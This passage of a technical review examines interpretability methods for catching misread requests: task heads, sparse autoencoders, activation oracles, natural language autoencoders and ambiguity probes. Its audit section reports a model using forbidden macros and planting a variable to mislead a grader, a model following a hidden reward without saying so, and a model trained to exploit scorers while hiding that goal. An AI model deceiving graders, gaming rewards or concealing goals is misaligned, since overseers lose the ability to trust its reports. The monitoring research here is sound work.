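For example, on "The capital city of Japan is", the top words for one head in that model's layer 16 include "cities" and "towns". The head gives the same words on "England: London; Korea: Seoul; Japan:", which doesn't contain the word "city", so it isn't simply picking up that word from the instruction. On "The company that produces Mini E is", it gives words for companies instead. A monitor therefore can't identify the task just from which heads are active and has to read the words they give.

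On average, 73% of a task's lexical task heads were the same whether the prompt used instructions or demonstrations. Davidson and colleagues found that function vectors share far fewer heads between the two kinds of prompt. Lexical task heads are also mostly different from the heads behind function vectors.

To test whether the model uses these heads, Zhuonan Yang and colleagues averaged their outputs over many prompts for a task, scaled up the averages and patched them into prompts that specified no task, such as "Japan:". This recovered 10% to 90% of the model's performance, depending on the task. Patching in the same heads' outputs from a related task, such as naming Japan's currency, did not have the same effect. So the words do reflect something the model uses, but for some tasks the model relies mostly on its other parts.

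The heads also affect longer outputs. When the model was given JavaScript problems, moderately strengthening the heads whose outputs translate to "Python" made it switch to Python 90% of the time. At a higher strength, it just repeated the word "Python". For two-step tasks, such as naming the capital of the country where a park is located, the researchers found separate heads for "country" and "capital". Activating both sets recovered 12 to 50% of performance.

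The criteria are rather loose for a monitor. A head can qualify for a task while identifying it on only 10% of prompts. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct has 1,024 heads, so step 3 examines more than 10,000 words per prompt, and some will probably match by accident. On "What company makes the Game Boy Advance? It's", the top words for one head include both "company" and "game". "Game" presumably comes from the product's name, but it is also on the word list for the task of naming an athlete's sport.

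Word lists written by three commercial language models led to similar heads, so the choice of words is not entirely arbitrary. But all 17 tasks have obvious names. For the teacher's register, a head that outputs "last" could indicate either sorting by last name or "give the previous item", since the study's list for that task also contains "last".

### The Bluesmobile prompt

In the clearest example of a misreading, the prompt was "Siri: Apple; Hwasong-6: North Korea; Bluesmobile:", and the intended task was to name each product's producer. The Bluesmobile is the car from the film *The Blues Brothers*, so the right answer is "Dodge", but the model answered "America".

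The second demonstration caused the trouble because it fits two tasks, naming a product's producer and naming its country. North Korea is both the producer and the country of origin of the Hwasong-6 missile. The first demonstration fits only the producer task, because Apple is not a country, so a careful reader would probably settle on producers.

Zhuonan Yang and colleagues then compared two groups of prompts. Each prompt in the ambiguous group contained the same misleading demonstration, followed by a different product as the query. The control group had the same queries and number of demonstrations, but used clear pairs such as "Gmail: Google". Compared with the control group, the ambiguous group had fewer heads that indicated the producer task, and their outputs were weaker. The heads that indicated the country task were more strongly active.

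One would expect this if the model had taken up the wrong task, or at least given it more weight. But some heads may output "country" only because "North Korea" is in the prompt, since the ambiguous prompts contain the name of a country and the example of a control pair does not. One could check this by adding a country's name to the control prompts in a place where it isn't an answer.

A second experiment largely avoids this problem. The model had to pick the even number from a list of two. The control demonstrations, "[2, 5] → 2" and "[3, 4] → 4", fit only the even-number rule. The ambiguous prompts used the same digits but reversed the second list to give "[4, 3] → 4", so both demonstrations also fit the rule "pick the first number". Accuracy was 94% on the control prompts and 0% on the ambiguous ones. Again, the ambiguous prompts had weaker signs of the target task and stronger signs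 of the competing one.

Here the model arguably didn't make a mistake. The two demonstrations fit both rules, and the even-number rule was the intended one only because the researchers had chosen it. As with the two teachers, the heads can at best show which task the model took up, not that it was the wrong one.

The words are also less convincing than in the capitals example. The heads supposedly tied to the even-number task translate to "pair", "two", "duo" and "couple", which describe a list of two numbers at least as well as evenness. The heads for the competing task give "first", "starting" and "beginning", which are much clearer. Because every ambiguous prompt used the same two demonstrations, the experiment in effect compares one set of demonstrations with another. Other demonstrations might give a smaller difference.

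### Weak signals without a competitor

The model sometimes gives another wrong answer for the Bluesmobile, "The Blues Brothers", which is neither the car's producer nor its country. Zhuonan Yang and colleagues interpret this as free association, in which the signal for the producer task is too weak to overcome the model's tendency to continue with related words. This explanation doesn't require a second task. The error doesn't fit neatly into any of the four failures, since the model seems not to have settled on a definite task.

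Several results support the idea that weak signals lead to errors. Prompts that the model answered correctly tended to activate more lexical task heads, with larger outputs, than prompts it got wrong. Adding demonstrations also increased the number of active heads and the size of their outputs. Accuracy rose with these measures in 14 of the 17 tasks. The researchers suggest that this may be part of how a model accumulates evidence for a task, as the Bayesian account describes.

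However, these are correlations, and a prompt with more demonstrations differs from a shorter one in many ways. The researchers therefore took prompts the model had answered incorrectly and replaced the lexical task heads' outputs with scaled-up averages from successful prompts. This repaired some, but not all, of the failures. After the repair, more of the later fact-retrieving heads had the correct answer among their top words, so the task signal seems to help the model choose which fact about a product to retrieve.

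The partial repair shows that strengthening the task signal can fix an answer. It doesn't prove that a weak signal caused the original failure, because the researchers made the signal stronger than it normally is on successful prompts. A strong enough signal for "company" might also override a competing task or compensate for a problem elsewhere. The remaining failures may have happened because the model lacked the fact, or because these heads play only a small part in the task.

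### Competition doesn't always lead to failure

Finding a competing task inside a model is not enough reason to raise an alarm, because the model may still do the right one. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025) tested Gemma-2 2B on past-tense prompts that included ambiguous examples such as "let → let", which also fit copying. With seven ambiguous examples out of ten, the model still gave the right past tense 95% of the time. Information from the ambiguous examples changed how the model represented the clear ones, which then overrode the misleading evidence. When an intervention reduced accuracy to 56%, the wrong answers were mostly copies.

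Other models handle conflicting evidence less well. In *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning*, Jiao, Wang and Hu (2026) gave four small Qwen and Llama models arithmetic problems in which a question mark stood for an unknown operation. In the prompt "8 ? 6 = 14, 3 ? 5 = 8, 7 ? 2 = 5, 9 ? 4 = 13", three examples are additions and one is a subtraction. One conflicting example lowered accuracy by an average of 16 percentage points across this task and another about invented words, and by 58 points in the worst case.

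When the odd example changed a correct answer to a wrong one, the wrong answer used that example's operation 81% of the time in Qwen3-4B and 71% of the time in Llama-3.2-3B. Picking at random between the two possible wrong operations would have matched it about half the time. The models seem to have applied the wrong rule rather than calculated badly.

Jiao and colleagues trained probes for each operation and found that the models represented both rules in their early and middle layers. But they trained each probe to detect whether an operation appeared in even one of the four demonstrations. A high score for subtraction therefore shows that the model represented the subtraction example, which it should do even when it adds correctly.

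The logit lens gives more relevant evidence, because it tracks what the model is about to output. The researchers asked the model to name the operation. At the last layer shown, the right operation had a probability of 0.53 and the wrong one 0.00 without the odd example, compared with 0.39 and 0.22 with it. But these are averages over many prompts, so they don't show whether the model split its probability between the two operations on any single prompt.

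### From explaining failures to detecting them

Zhuonan Yang and colleagues wanted to explain why models respond so differently to different prompts for the same task, and group comparisons are a reasonable way to do that. They knew the intended task and the competing task in advance, wrote a word list for each, and checked whether the heads differed on average. The paper and its appendices don't report how well the heads predict the outcome of a single prompt. They give no per-prompt error rate, false alarm rate, or measure of how often a misreading would go unnoticed.

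Even when a measure differs on average between two groups of prompts, it may not reliably tell which group a single prompt belongs to. Jiao and colleagues measured the entropy of Qwen3-4B's next-token probabilities, which is higher when the model is less certain. It averaged 0.095 on clean prompts and 0.116 on prompts with an odd example, with standard deviations of 0.024 and 0.022. If the standard deviations describe variation across prompts, and that variation is roughly bell-shaped, a threshold halfway between the averages would flag about a third of the clean prompts and miss about a third of those with an odd example. The lexical task heads might do better or worse, but the published averages aren't enough to tell.

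Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Easier to Judge than to Find*, came closer to a test on single prompts. They gave Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B five classification tasks, trying each training question with 20 random sets of demonstrations. They then trained a probe on the last layer's hidden states to predict whether the model would answer correctly, and it separated successes from failures well.

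That probe doesn't show which kind of failure occurred. Every prompt also stated the task explicitly, for example by telling the model to classify a question into one of six categories, so in many of the errors the model probably had the right task but did it badly. The probe may also have partly learned to recognise hard questions. When Llama 3 8B sorted questions by type, 64% of the test questions were so easy that it got them right with 96% of random demonstration sets. Another 7% were so hard that it got them right with only 3% of the sets.

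Researchers often score a detector by its AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen failure gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success, with ties counting as half. Random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect detector scores 1. Suppose a model gets ten prompts for each of two questions, and answers the easy question correctly on nine and the hard question correctly on one. A detector gives every hard-question prompt the same high score and every easy-question prompt the same low score. The ten failures and ten successes form 100 pairs, of which the detector ranks 81 correctly, ranks one incorrectly and ties 18. Its AUROC is (81 + 9) / 100 = 0.90, even though it can't predict which prompts for a given question will fail.

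In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026), a predictor of AI agent failure that used only each task's difficulty, and nothing about the current attempt, had an AUROC of 0.945 across all tasks but exactly 0.50, or chance, within each task. *Continue or Restart?* (2026) reported the same pattern for coding agents, with 0.97 across tasks and 0.50 within them. A detector for misread requests should therefore be tested on whether it can distinguish good and bad prompts that contain the same query.

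### An experiment that would test detection

The existing methods are enough to run such a test. It could go like this:

1. Choose many pairs of tasks that share some examples but give different answers to the query, such as naming a product's producer and naming its country. Keep only queries that the model answers correctly for both tasks when the demonstrations are clear. For the Bluesmobile, it would need to know both "Dodge" and "America". This removes most cases of bad execution.
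2. Put each query in many prompts with different demonstrations, so that the model sometimes does the intended task and sometimes the competing one. A reasonable starting point is two ambiguous examples for every clear one, the ratio that *How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* used to keep its accuracy measure away from both extremes.
3. Choose the lexical task heads and the alarm threshold on one set of prompts, then freeze them. Before the model answers each new prompt, record how strongly the heads name each task.
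4. Sort the answers into those that fit the intended task, those that fit the competing task and those that fit neither.
5. Report how often the alarm catches a wrong-task answer and how often it goes off on a correct one, along with the AUROC within each query.

If the heads are a good guide to the inferred task, the different failures should produce different patterns:

| Heads for the intended task | Heads for the competing task | Answer | Likely failure |
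|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | Strong | Fits the competing task | Wrong task inferred |
| Moderate | Moderate | Fits either task | Torn between tasks |
| Strong | Weak | Fits the competing task | Right task inferred but not acted on |
| Strong | Weak | Fits neither task | Right task carried out badly |
| Weak | Weak | A loosely related word | No clear task inferred |

The averages that Zhuonan Yang and colleagues report can't distinguish the first two rows, so the test has to score single prompts. Confirming the third row also requires an intervention.

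The detector should also have to beat simpler methods. One is a classifier that reads only the prompt's text and might learn that "North Korea" tends to cause mistakes. Another is to compare the probabilities the model gives to "Dodge" and "America" just before it answers. That comparison could be hard to beat when answers are one word long. The heads would be more useful than the comparison if they revealed the wrong task earlier, or in requests where nobody can list the possible answers in advance.

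Finally, some of the competing tasks should be missing from the detector's word lists. A monitor with lists for "company" and "country" might detect that the company signal is weak when the model interprets a prompt as asking for a product's release year, but it couldn't identify that task. Adding a list for every possible task would take a lot of work and increase the number of accidental matches. Decoders that describe an activation in free text don't need word lists, so they could in principle name a task that nobody had thought of.

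## Reading the inferred task in words

Like word lists, probes cover only the tasks that someone thought of in advance, but misunderstandings are often unforeseen.

One way around this is to split activations into thousands of features without deciding in advance what they mean. The other is to train a language model to describe activations in plain English. The second method has given the clearest examples of a large commercial model misreading a request, but it's hard to know whether a description comes from the activation or is just a good guess.

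### Splitting activations into features

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that approximates an activation as a sum of a few directions from a long list. In its simplest form, it takes an activation x and computes a strength for every feature,

f = σ(Wx + b),

where σ turns negative values into zero. It then rebuilds the activation from those strengths:

x̂ = Df + c.

Training reduces the difference between x and x̂ while penalising the total feature strength in f, so only a few features are active at once. Each column of D is one feature's direction. After training, researchers work out what a feature means by reading the texts that activate it most.

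Kharlapenko, Shabalin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Sparse Feature Circuits For Studying In-Context Learning*, used this method to break task vectors into features, mainly in the small open model Gemma-1 2B. Feeding a task vector straight into the autoencoder returned more than ten features on average, most of them irrelevant, and the rebuilt vector had less effect on the model than the original. The researchers therefore trained the feature strengths further, to use as few features as possible while keeping the vector's effect on prompts without demonstrations. This removed about 70% of the active features with little or no loss of effect.

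Many of the remaining features were what the researchers call task-execution features. In the ordinary phrase "hot and cold", the one for antonyms is active on "and", just before the opposite appears. In prompts made of demonstrations, about 90% of these features' total activation was on the arrows. Steering with a single execution feature usually helped with one task and did not affect unrelated ones. Translation was an exception, because the translation tasks shared a general feature and needed a second one to specify the language.

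The researchers also found task-detection features, which are active once a task has been done. About 97% of their activation fell on the answers in the demonstrations. They worked best for steering at layer 11, one layer before the execution features. Removing the detection features' directions made the matching execution features much weaker on most tasks, but the link was weak for two tasks, including turning verbs into gerunds. The model seems to detect the task in the completed examples and use that to prepare the next answer.

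A monitor could use both detection and execution features. If the teacher's prompt included surname-sorted lists, an active detection feature for surname sorting and an inactive execution feature might indicate that the model had detected the right task but wasn't about to execute it. Kharlapenko and colleagues didn't test this. They also found their features by optimising for tasks they already knew, so the method depended on a list of tasks. The model often had several competing features for detecting or executing a task, so one inactive feature would be weak evidence that the task was missing.

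### From Patchscopes to activation oracles

Patchscopes, a method from 2024, requires no training. A researcher copies the activation of one token into a separate prompt, such as "The name of the city is", and lets the model continue. LatentQA, from the same year, trains a second copy of the model as a decoder that answers questions about the first copy's activations, such as "What is the assistant's tone?" The activations used for training come from conversations in which the first copy had a system prompt (a set of background instructions), for example to act like a pirate.

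Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this to much more varied training data. An activation oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model it examines. Its input is a layer number, a placeholder token for each activation, and a question. After the oracle's second layer, the researchers add each activation v to the hidden state h at its placeholder:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v / ‖v‖.

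The rescaling gives every activation the same length as the hidden state it joins, so only the activation's direction matters. The output is an answer in ordinary text.

The oracles trained on about a million examples of three kinds: the LatentQA questions, yes-or-no questions about a text (such as whether a review is positive), and prompts to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the activations. The last kind needs no labels, so researchers can make as many examples as they like.

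Karvonen and colleagues also tested whether the oracles could recover information a model was hiding. In the test closest to reading an inferred task, Llama-3.3-70B received an ordinary question and an extra instruction in base64, a standard way of encoding text. The model had been fine-tuned to follow such instructions without revealing them. The oracle recovered the instruction 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best earlier interpretability method. So an oracle can often name a task that the answer doesn't state, although anyone with the full prompt could have decoded the instruction directly.

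In a harder test, versions of Gemma-2-9B gave hints about a secret word that they had learned never to say. The oracle named the word, which wasn't in the prompt, 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability method. Prompting was still competitive and beat the oracle on one of the three secret-keeping tests.

### Natural language autoencoders

An oracle needs training questions with known answers, and the person using it has to know what to ask. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method with neither requirement. It uses two copies of the model under study. The first, the verbaliser, receives one activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, reads only the description and tries to reproduce the activation.

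The training signal is the squared difference between the original activation h and the reconstruction ĥ. The reconstructor learns to reduce it directly, while the verbaliser learns by reinforcement learning, with a higher reward for descriptions that lead to better reconstructions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success as the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²),

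where h̄ is the average activation. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1.

This objective doesn't require readable English, and in some early runs the descriptions became garbled while the score went up. The researchers therefore first trained both copies on summaries of text written by Claude Opus 4.5, which gave scores of about 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised the scores to between 0.6 and 0.8.

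The verbaliser doesn't need a question, so its output can include a task that nobody thought to ask about. A question can also prompt a guess. If someone asks an oracle whether the model is sorting by surname, the answer could be yes only because that sounds plausible.

### Misread requests in Claude

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, used these descriptions in the safety audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, it replied in Russian. The descriptions suggested that the model had taken the user to be a native Russian speaker writing in English. References to Russian appeared well before the reply began, and even before the word "vodka", the most obvious cue in the prompt. The model still answered in Russian after the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne".

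The same pattern appeared in four other transcripts, with Chinese, Korean, Arabic and Spanish. In each, the descriptions repeatedly mentioned the language the model later used and rarely mentioned other foreign languages. The researchers therefore suspected a fault in the training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language.

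This is a real misreading of a request, and a monitor could have caught it before the reply. The reply showed that something had gone wrong, but not that the model had formed a false belief about the user. But the researchers chose these five transcripts because the model had already switched languages, so the transcripts don't show how often similar descriptions would appear before a normal reply.

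In another case, the user asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the system prompt contained a line of code that rewarded even numbers. The model answered "42" without mentioning the reward. The descriptions showed it considering both odd and even answers before it committed to either, which resembles a conflict between two tasks.

The researchers then edited the descriptions so that even numbers led to a penalty instead of a reward. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the two activations. The model gave odd numbers more often than it did with a random steering vector, so the descriptions had probably captured something that influenced the choice. The behaviour was fragile, though, and didn't seem to occur through Anthropic's public interface.

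A monitor also has to distinguish misreadings from deliberate violations. In a training transcript from another Anthropic model, Claude Mythos Preview, the instructions prohibited macros. The model used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used=True". The descriptions suggested that it was thinking about how to mislead a grader, so it had apparently understood the instruction.

A model may also understand what a request asks for but suspect that the request is a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues sampled 50 tokens from each reply and flagged the transcript if any of the 50 descriptions referred to an evaluation. They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, including seven on which the model never mentioned being tested. They also flagged two of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding work, both conversations about designing evaluations. They warn against reading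 the percentages as the model's degree of belief, partly because the 50-token rule is arbitrary.

The descriptions also helped to uncover a hidden goal. Researchers had trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to exploit known flaws in the models that score its answers, and to conceal this. AI agents investigating it sometimes identified the goal using the descriptions, without seeing its training data. Sparse autoencoders trained on similarly generic text revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the goal that connected them. However, the verbaliser began as a copy of the model with the hidden goal, so its weights already contained the relevant knowledge.

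### Good reconstructions can come from false descriptions

Suppose the verbaliser wrote "sorting by surname" whenever the model was sorting by first name, and the reconstructor had learned to reverse the swap. The reconstruction would be perfect even though every description was wrong. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that, in an artificial setting where the true content was known, verbalisers and reconstructors trained together consistently developed similar private codes, in which the reconstruction depended on false wording.

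Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for codes by paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French. Reconstruction got only slightly worse, so a code based on exact wording is unlikely, but translation would not remove a consistent swap between surnames and first names. Their edit from "reward" to "penalty" is a better check, because a swapped code should have steered the model in the wrong direction. For the teacher's request, one could change "first name" to "surname" in the description and see whether the reconstructed difference makes the model sort by surname.

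A description can also identify an activation without giving much useful information about it. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) takes its title from this objection. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an independent version of the method whose descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but simple linear probes were better at classifying the same activations.

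Even without a code, many of the details are false. On a text about Korean historical records, the Opus 4.6 verbaliser named a specific chronicle that the text didn't mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about specific details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Training didn't noticeably reduce the rate of false claims. This makes misread requests harder to catch, because the intended and competing tasks often share a theme. If a verbaliser described the task as putting a list of names in order, that would probably be reliable, but whether it said to sort by surname or first name may be made up.

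### The decoder may be guessing

A decoder is itself a language model, so it could reconstruct the prompt from the activations and work out a likely answer on its own, without learning anything about how the other model understood the prompt. Millicent Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?*, tested for this in Patchscopes and a decoder trained on LatentQA. The questions came from earlier evaluations and asked for facts such as a country's currency. As a control, the researchers gave the same kind of model the original text without the activations.

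| Model | LatentQA decoder | Patchscopes | Text only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.68 |

Answering from the text alone matched or beat both decoders on average. The researchers also trained a model to reconstruct the prompt from Llama's activations, and answering from the reconstructed text did about as well as the LatentQA decoder on most question types. So high scores on these questions don't show that a decoder reads anything beyond the prompt.

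They then taught a target model facts about invented people, which the decoder couldn't have learned. When the facts were also made up, both decoders scored zero on every question. In another version, the researchers shuffled real foods, sports and countries among the people, so that the facts no longer fitted the stereotypes suggested by their names. The decoder scored higher against the original, stereotypical answers than against the facts the target model had learned, so its answers seemed to come from its own associations with the names.

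For the teacher's request, a decoder might recover the words "alphabetical order" and assume sorting by first name because that's its own default. The decoder started as a copy of the model, so the model may well have the same default. The description would then often be right, but it could miss unusual cases where the model interpreted the request differently.

Using a copy of the model as the decoder can also make it miss information. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) studied oracles built from models that had learned to hide a particular word, and found that these oracles were poor at recovering that word from the model's activations. A decoder built from the model under examination may therefore inherit its learned behaviors, such as hiding information, along with its knowledge.

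Karvonen and colleagues responded by testing their oracles on a rebuilt version of the shuffled-facts experiment. Open-model oracles named the right attribute about 14% of the time, compared with about 5% for untrained models, and the Claude Haiku 3.5 oracle reached 35%. Most of the answers were still wrong, but the oracles must have got some of this information from the activations, since neither the prompt nor their training contained it.

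### Keeping the text the same

A stronger control keeps the text the same and changes only the model's internal state. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) did this with three copies of a model that had each learned to conceal a different word. Given the same prompt, a verbaliser trained only on the original model produced a different reading for each copy, which it could not have done by just repeating the prompt.

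Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026), in *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, ran a test closer to a misunderstood request. They gave Qwen3-32B pairs of puzzles, one complete and one missing necessary information. The complete puzzle might give a swimming pool's length and width, while the other gave only its area. They took neutral phrases, such as "That means we only need to", from the model's reasoning about the complete puzzle and inserted them into its reasoning about the incomplete one, so the oracle received activations for the same tokens in both cases.

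In 53 of 54 comparisons, the oracle gave the same answer about whether information was missing. It reported a gap 59% of the time when there was none, and never correctly identified a real one. This is discouraging for underspecified requests, but the activations at such neutral phrases may not carry the information. A probe on the same activations would help settle that.

Jakkli and colleagues also found that oracles could detect a very weak steering vector for talking like a pirate before its effect was visible in the text. These results suggest that decoders can detect changes that researchers impose through fine-tuning or steering, but may miss the subtler differences that come from a change in the prompt alone. Misread requests usually involve these subtler differences. To test for a misreading, researchers could put different cues about surnames early in the prompt, keep the final sentence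 the same, and give the decoder activations only from that sentence.

Some of the poor results may come from how researchers used the oracles. In a test of whether a model was just agreeing with the user, Jakkli and colleagues reported AUROCs of 0.55 to 0.60. Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) point out in *Building Better Activation Oracles* that Qwen oracles tend to answer "No" to everything. On a similar task, they found that the original oracle had an accuracy of 0.50 but an AUROC of 0.83 when they used the relative probabilities of "Yes" and "No". This doesn't fully explain the low scores that Jakkli and colleagues reported, which were already AUROCs, unless they were calculated from the final answers alone.

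Bauer and colleagues also trained new oracles on questions about what a model would go on to think, and chose questions that were hard to answer from the text so far. Together with several other changes, this raised the average score on their benchmark from 0.244 to 0.435, where 0 is chance. They still describe the gain in ability as marginal and say the oracles frequently invent details. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) tries to reduce such errors by having the decoder write out what it finds before it receives the question.

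An oracle's answer also doesn't show how certain it is. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) addresses this problem. One simple remedy is to ask the same question several times. On the secret-word test, Bauer and colleagues measured 46.6% accuracy from a single token. When they sampled ten answers and kept only the cases in which at least eight agreed, 94.3% of the remaining answers were right, but only 19.4% of the cases remained.

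However, agreement can't reveal a decoder's biases. When Jakkli and colleagues asked an oracle what number the model was about to produce, it repeatedly answered "10" or "12", even when the correct answer was −8369. An oracle biased toward reading "alphabetical order" as order by first name could give the same answer ten times out of ten, whatever the teacher's model was about to do.

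## Probes that detect ambiguous requests

If the aim is to make the model stop and ask a question, a monitor only has to detect that the request is ambiguous, not name the task the model has inferred. A probe can give this yes-or-no answer. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, trained probes that did this with 91 to 97% accuracy. They also found that one to three numbers in the model's activations were nearly enough on their own. However, the clear questions in their data tend to be longer than the ambiguous ones, so the probes may partly measure length.

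### Training on pairs of questions

The questions came from two datasets. For AmbigQA, annotators looked for questions with several plausible readings and rewrote each one to fit a single reading. "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" becomes "Who won MVP at the NBA All-Star game in 2018?" SituatedQA contains questions whose answers depend on a time or place, so "Who was the president in 1989?" becomes "Who was the president in 1989 in Russia?" Zhang and colleagues labelled the originals ambiguous and the rewrites clear. (The question about the president is really underspecified, since only the country is missing, but the study uses one label for both problems.)

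They tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, all trained to follow instructions. The method is simple:

1. Run the model on a question and save the hidden state h after layer 14 at each of the question's T tokens.
2. Average the hidden states: h̄ = (h₁ + h₂ + … + h_T) / T.
3. Fit a weight for each entry of h̄, and a constant b, so that σ(w·h̄ + b) is close to 1 for ambiguous questions and close to 0 for clear ones. Here σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.
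4. Test the probe on new questions.

The researchers trained each probe on 400 questions of each kind and tested it on 1,000 of each. To find the entries of h̄ that mattered most to the probe, they ranked them by the size of their weights and added random noise to the top few. Accuracy fell sharply after they disturbed one entry in Mistral and Gemma, or three in Llama. They call these entries ambiguity-encoding neurons, though each is a single position in the residual stream. New probes given only these entries did almost as well as the originals.

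| Model | Selected neurons | AmbigQA, all entries | AmbigQA, selected only | SituatedQA, all entries | SituatedQA, selected only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 2070 | 93.3% | 90.3% | 94.1% | 92.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 788, 1384, 4062 | 90.7% | 88.6% | 95.4% | 94.0% |
| Gemma 7B | 1995 | 95.3% | 92.0% | 97.1% | 96.9% |

The same neurons ranked highest for both datasets, and probes trained on one dataset also worked on the other. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models represent ambiguity in a compact form that isn't specific to one set of questions.

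When prompted to detect the ambiguity themselves, the models were only 47 to 60% accurate, where guessing gives 50%. This comparison favours the probe, which learned from 800 labelled questions, while the prompts contained a few examples at most. A fairer comparison would be with a classifier trained on only the text of the same 800 questions, which the study doesn't include. Such a classifier might do well just by learning that the clear questions mention more countries and years.

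### Massive activations and question length

The number of Mistral's neuron, 2070, also appears in earlier work on a different subject. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, found that a few entries in the residual stream are far larger than the rest. They call an activation massive if its size is above 100 and at least roughly 1,000 times the median. Massive activations appear in a few fixed dimensions and at a few tokens, mostly the first token and, in some models, punctuation or words like "and" and "of". In Mistral 7B and the related Mixtral 8x7B, one of those dimensions is 2070. Mistral's residual stream has 4,096 dimensions, so a match by chance is unlikely.

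Massive activations hardly depend on what the text is about. In Llama 2 7B, the largest averaged about 2,557 across 100 texts, with a standard deviation of 141. The model worked as well as before when Sun and colleagues replaced the massive activations with their averages, but it broke down completely when they set just four of them to zero. They conclude that models use these activations as internal constants.

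A constant shouldn't be able to tell an ambiguous question from a clear one. But Zhang and colleagues averaged over tokens, and this turns a constant into a measure of length. Suppose dimension 2070 has the value M at the first token and values near zero everywhere else. Its average over the question is then

h̄(2070) ≈ M / T.

If M is 300, a question of 10 tokens has an average of 30. Adding two one-token words of context lowers the average to 25. That gap of 5 is very large compared with the usual size of other entries in the residual stream. A probe that reads only this dimension could then separate the questions with a cutoff on the average, but because the average is M/T, this is equivalent to a cutoff on the number of tokens, T.

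The calculation is simplest if only one token has a massive activation. Inputs to these models usually start with a special beginning-of-sequence token. Oh, Shin and Oh (2024) found in *House of Cards* that when Mistral 7B receives this token, the massive activation moves there and disappears from the first full stop. In Llama 3 8B, the same token has massive activations and punctuation has none. Because a token's activations cannot reflect later tokens, the first token's value is the same for every question that starts with it. Any difference in the average must come from the number of tokens or from the much smaller values at the other tokens.

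Zhang and colleagues used a later release of Mistral 7B (version 0.3) than the other two studies did, but it also has massive activations. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Roy Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) measured this version's perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting text. Perplexity stayed at 4.99 when they replaced the massive activations with averages from other texts, and rose above 26 million when they set the activations to zero.

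The evidence for the other two models is weaker. Sun and colleagues found massive activations in Llama 3 8B, but their text doesn't list the dimensions, so we can't tell from it whether they match 788, 1384 and 4062. *From Attention to Activation*, a 2024 paper, includes Llama 3.1 8B, the exact version that Zhang and colleagues used, among models whose outlier activations persist in the same dimensions across layers. Its text doesn't list the dimensions either. Owen and colleagues found massive activations in Gemma 7B only when the input began with the special token, and they don't say whether dimension 1995 is involved. Anyone with the models could check by printing the largest entries at the first token.

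Some of Zhang and colleagues' other results fit the length explanation. The selected neurons had much larger differences in average activation between ambiguous and clear questions than other neurons, as expected if a huge constant were divided by different lengths. The probes also reached nearly full accuracy before layer 5, and Sun and colleagues found that Mistral's massive activations form in layer 2. Although neuron 2070 ranked first in Mistral on both AmbigQA and SituatedQA, the next four neurons were entirely different. The same was true of Gemma. If the models had a general representation of ambiguity, one might expect more overlap.

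Transfer between the datasets isn't evidence against this explanation. The clear questions in both are rewrites with added context, so a probe that had learned "longer means clear" from one would do well on the other.

The main reason for doubt is that length may not separate the questions well enough. If the lengths of both kinds of question follow bell curves with a standard deviation of two words, and the clear ones are two words longer on average, the best possible cutoff is right only 69% of the time. The gap would have to be about five words for a cutoff to reach 90%. In both pairs quoted above, the clear question is two words longer. If those pairs are typical, neuron 2070 must respond to something besides length to reach 90.3%, but if most rewrites add more words, length could explain nearly all of its accuracy.

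Zhang and colleagues don't report question lengths or any test that holds length constant, and no published replication seems to do so either. The length explanation is therefore an unconfirmed inference from comparing their paper with Sun and colleagues'. It also applies mainly to the claim about single neurons, because the full probes read thousands of other entries, some of which may well carry information about ambiguity. The noise test can't rule this out, because it disturbed a probe that had already learned to rely on the selected neurons. A probe trained without those neurons might work nearly as well using another signal.

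### Whether the other tests rule out length

To check for false alarms, Zhang and colleagues ran the small probes on 1,000 questions from TriviaQA, a trivia dataset whose questions are mostly unambiguous. The probes correctly classified 89 to 99% of them as clear. But trivia questions are often long because they are packed with clues, so a classifier that simply labeled long questions as clear would also get most of them right. A probe that labeled every question as clear would get a perfect score. A more useful test set would include short clear questions, such as "Who wrote Hamlet?", and long ambiguous ones.

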